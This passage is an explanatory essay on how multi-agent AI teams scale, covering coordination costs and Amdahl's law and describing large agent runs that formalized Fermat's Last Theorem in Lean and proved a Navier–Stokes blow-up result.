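Because the total budget was fixed, each agent in a team of four had about a quarter of it. The experiment therefore shows when splitting a fixed budget is worthwhile, but not what happens when a developer adds agents without reducing the budget for each. Anthropic added agents in this second way in a research tool where a lead agent sends others to search the web. The tool beat a single agent by 90.2% in the company's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. It also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and the amount of text explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from teamwork. Anthropic found that the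 tool was especially good at questions that agents could pursue in several independent directions at once.

Some small teams gain nothing from having separate members. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) compared teams of three or four agents that worked in turn, for instance one writing a program, one criticizing it and one fixing it, with a single agent given instructions for all the roles. The single agent was about as accurate and used 54% less text on average. Li notes that this method cannot replace agents that make independent attempts, because an agent working in a single conversation sees its own earlier answers.

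### The cost of coordination

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If every agent had to keep up with all the others, the total work of reading messages would grow roughly as the square of n, as it did when every search on early Gnutella went to every user. Some work also has to happen in order. If a share s of the job cannot be divided, n agents can finish at most

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

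times as fast as one. This rule, known as Amdahl's law, ignores the time agents spend on messages.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Greatest speedup if 5% of the work cannot be divided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 times |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19.6 times |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 20.0 times |

In this example, going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes the work at most 19% faster, while the number of possible pairs of agents grows 10,000-fold. A coordinator cuts the number of links to one per agent, but every message then has to pass through it, which can create a bottleneck.

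Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team took grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. The exponent is a rough guide, because they fitted it to very small teams that also differed in how they were organized. In a separate test with one to nine agents, performance rose and then fell as the team grew. One Google model did best with seven agents, while a stronger one peaked with fewer when its agents debated.

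Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, kept the model and instructions the same and varied only the number of agents, from one to 32, on eight web programming tasks. Text per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. They take eight as the most efficient number, but this test did not measure the programs' quality. An agent can also produce less text because it has less to do, so the result is better evidence that large teams become expensive than that eight agents do the best work.

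### Computer-checked proofs

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995, and the agents rewrote a simplified version of it for the proof assistant Lean, filling in every step that mathematicians leave out. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and produced about 6 billion tokens of output and 13 million lines of Lean.

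Agents can do much of this work at the same time, even though each theorem relies on earlier ones. Once an agent has written down exactly what a theorem says, others can use it in their proofs before anyone has proved it. If the statement is false, all the work that relies on it is wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it started, and that they caught several false ones early. Lean then checked the proofs. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the final theorem.

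Having many agents was not enough by itself. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. As with Gnutella, a new design solved the coordination problem. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which. They used the map to choose what to prove next and could search for results that others had already proved.

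Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents and finished in 28.7 hours, according to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). This time the agents had only ordinary programming tools and a shared database, and one of them led the other 999. Within ten minutes the leader had set up tables for assigning tasks and sharing notes. It first divided the agents among 60 statements. After about 27 minutes they had proved three, so the leader postponed 47 hard ones and moved almost all the agents to the remaining ten. Later, the other agents began to create and take on tasks without waiting for orders. About 750 of them worked on the hardest part, which they split into 2,418 smaller tasks.

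Kim and colleagues had left open whether large groups of agents could organize themselves usefully, and these agents did. The number of agents may not explain this, because Anthropic had told the leader to divide up the work and the model was newer than in the first run.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one seventh as long. Having more agents probably accounts for some of the speed, but it would not explain the shorter proof or the lower total output. The second run also used a newer model, and its agents had a list of the main intermediate results to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier work. If the first run used 50 agents, the second used 20 times as many, so even with these advantages the speedup was less than proportional to the number of agents.

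Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used agents to translate the Stacks Project into about 16 million lines of Lean. The Stacks Project is a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory. Its theorems build on one another, so the agents had to keep all the connections between them intact. The agents had only a loose hierarchy and found tasks they could do in parallel, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

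### The Navier–Stokes problem

Fermat's Last Theorem and the results in the Stacks Project already had proofs that agents could follow. OpenAI used a much larger group of agents to find a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and encouraged them to try different approaches. Agents could send messages only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.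 Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, an average of about 270 each if there were 10,000 agents. If each message went to only one other agent, at least 94% of the possible pairs never exchanged a message. Limiting which agents exchanged messages probably kept coordination manageable.

The effort used 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI told reporters that it cost "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. Even if one agent could eventually have done everything they did, running so many at once cut an impractically long search to less than four days.

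But a much smaller group of agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. That took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. OpenAI then gave this result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. In August, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with language models, had also proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. They followed an approach from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American.

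The Euler result suggests that the strength of the model mattered a lot. OpenAI was using an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and during the run replaced it with a version that had been trained further. It also moved agents over from other problems. The model, the number of agents and the information the agents had all changed within a few days. OpenAI did not report giving the same model and hints to a smaller group, so its account does not show whether 100 or 1,000 agents could also have solved Navier–Stokes.
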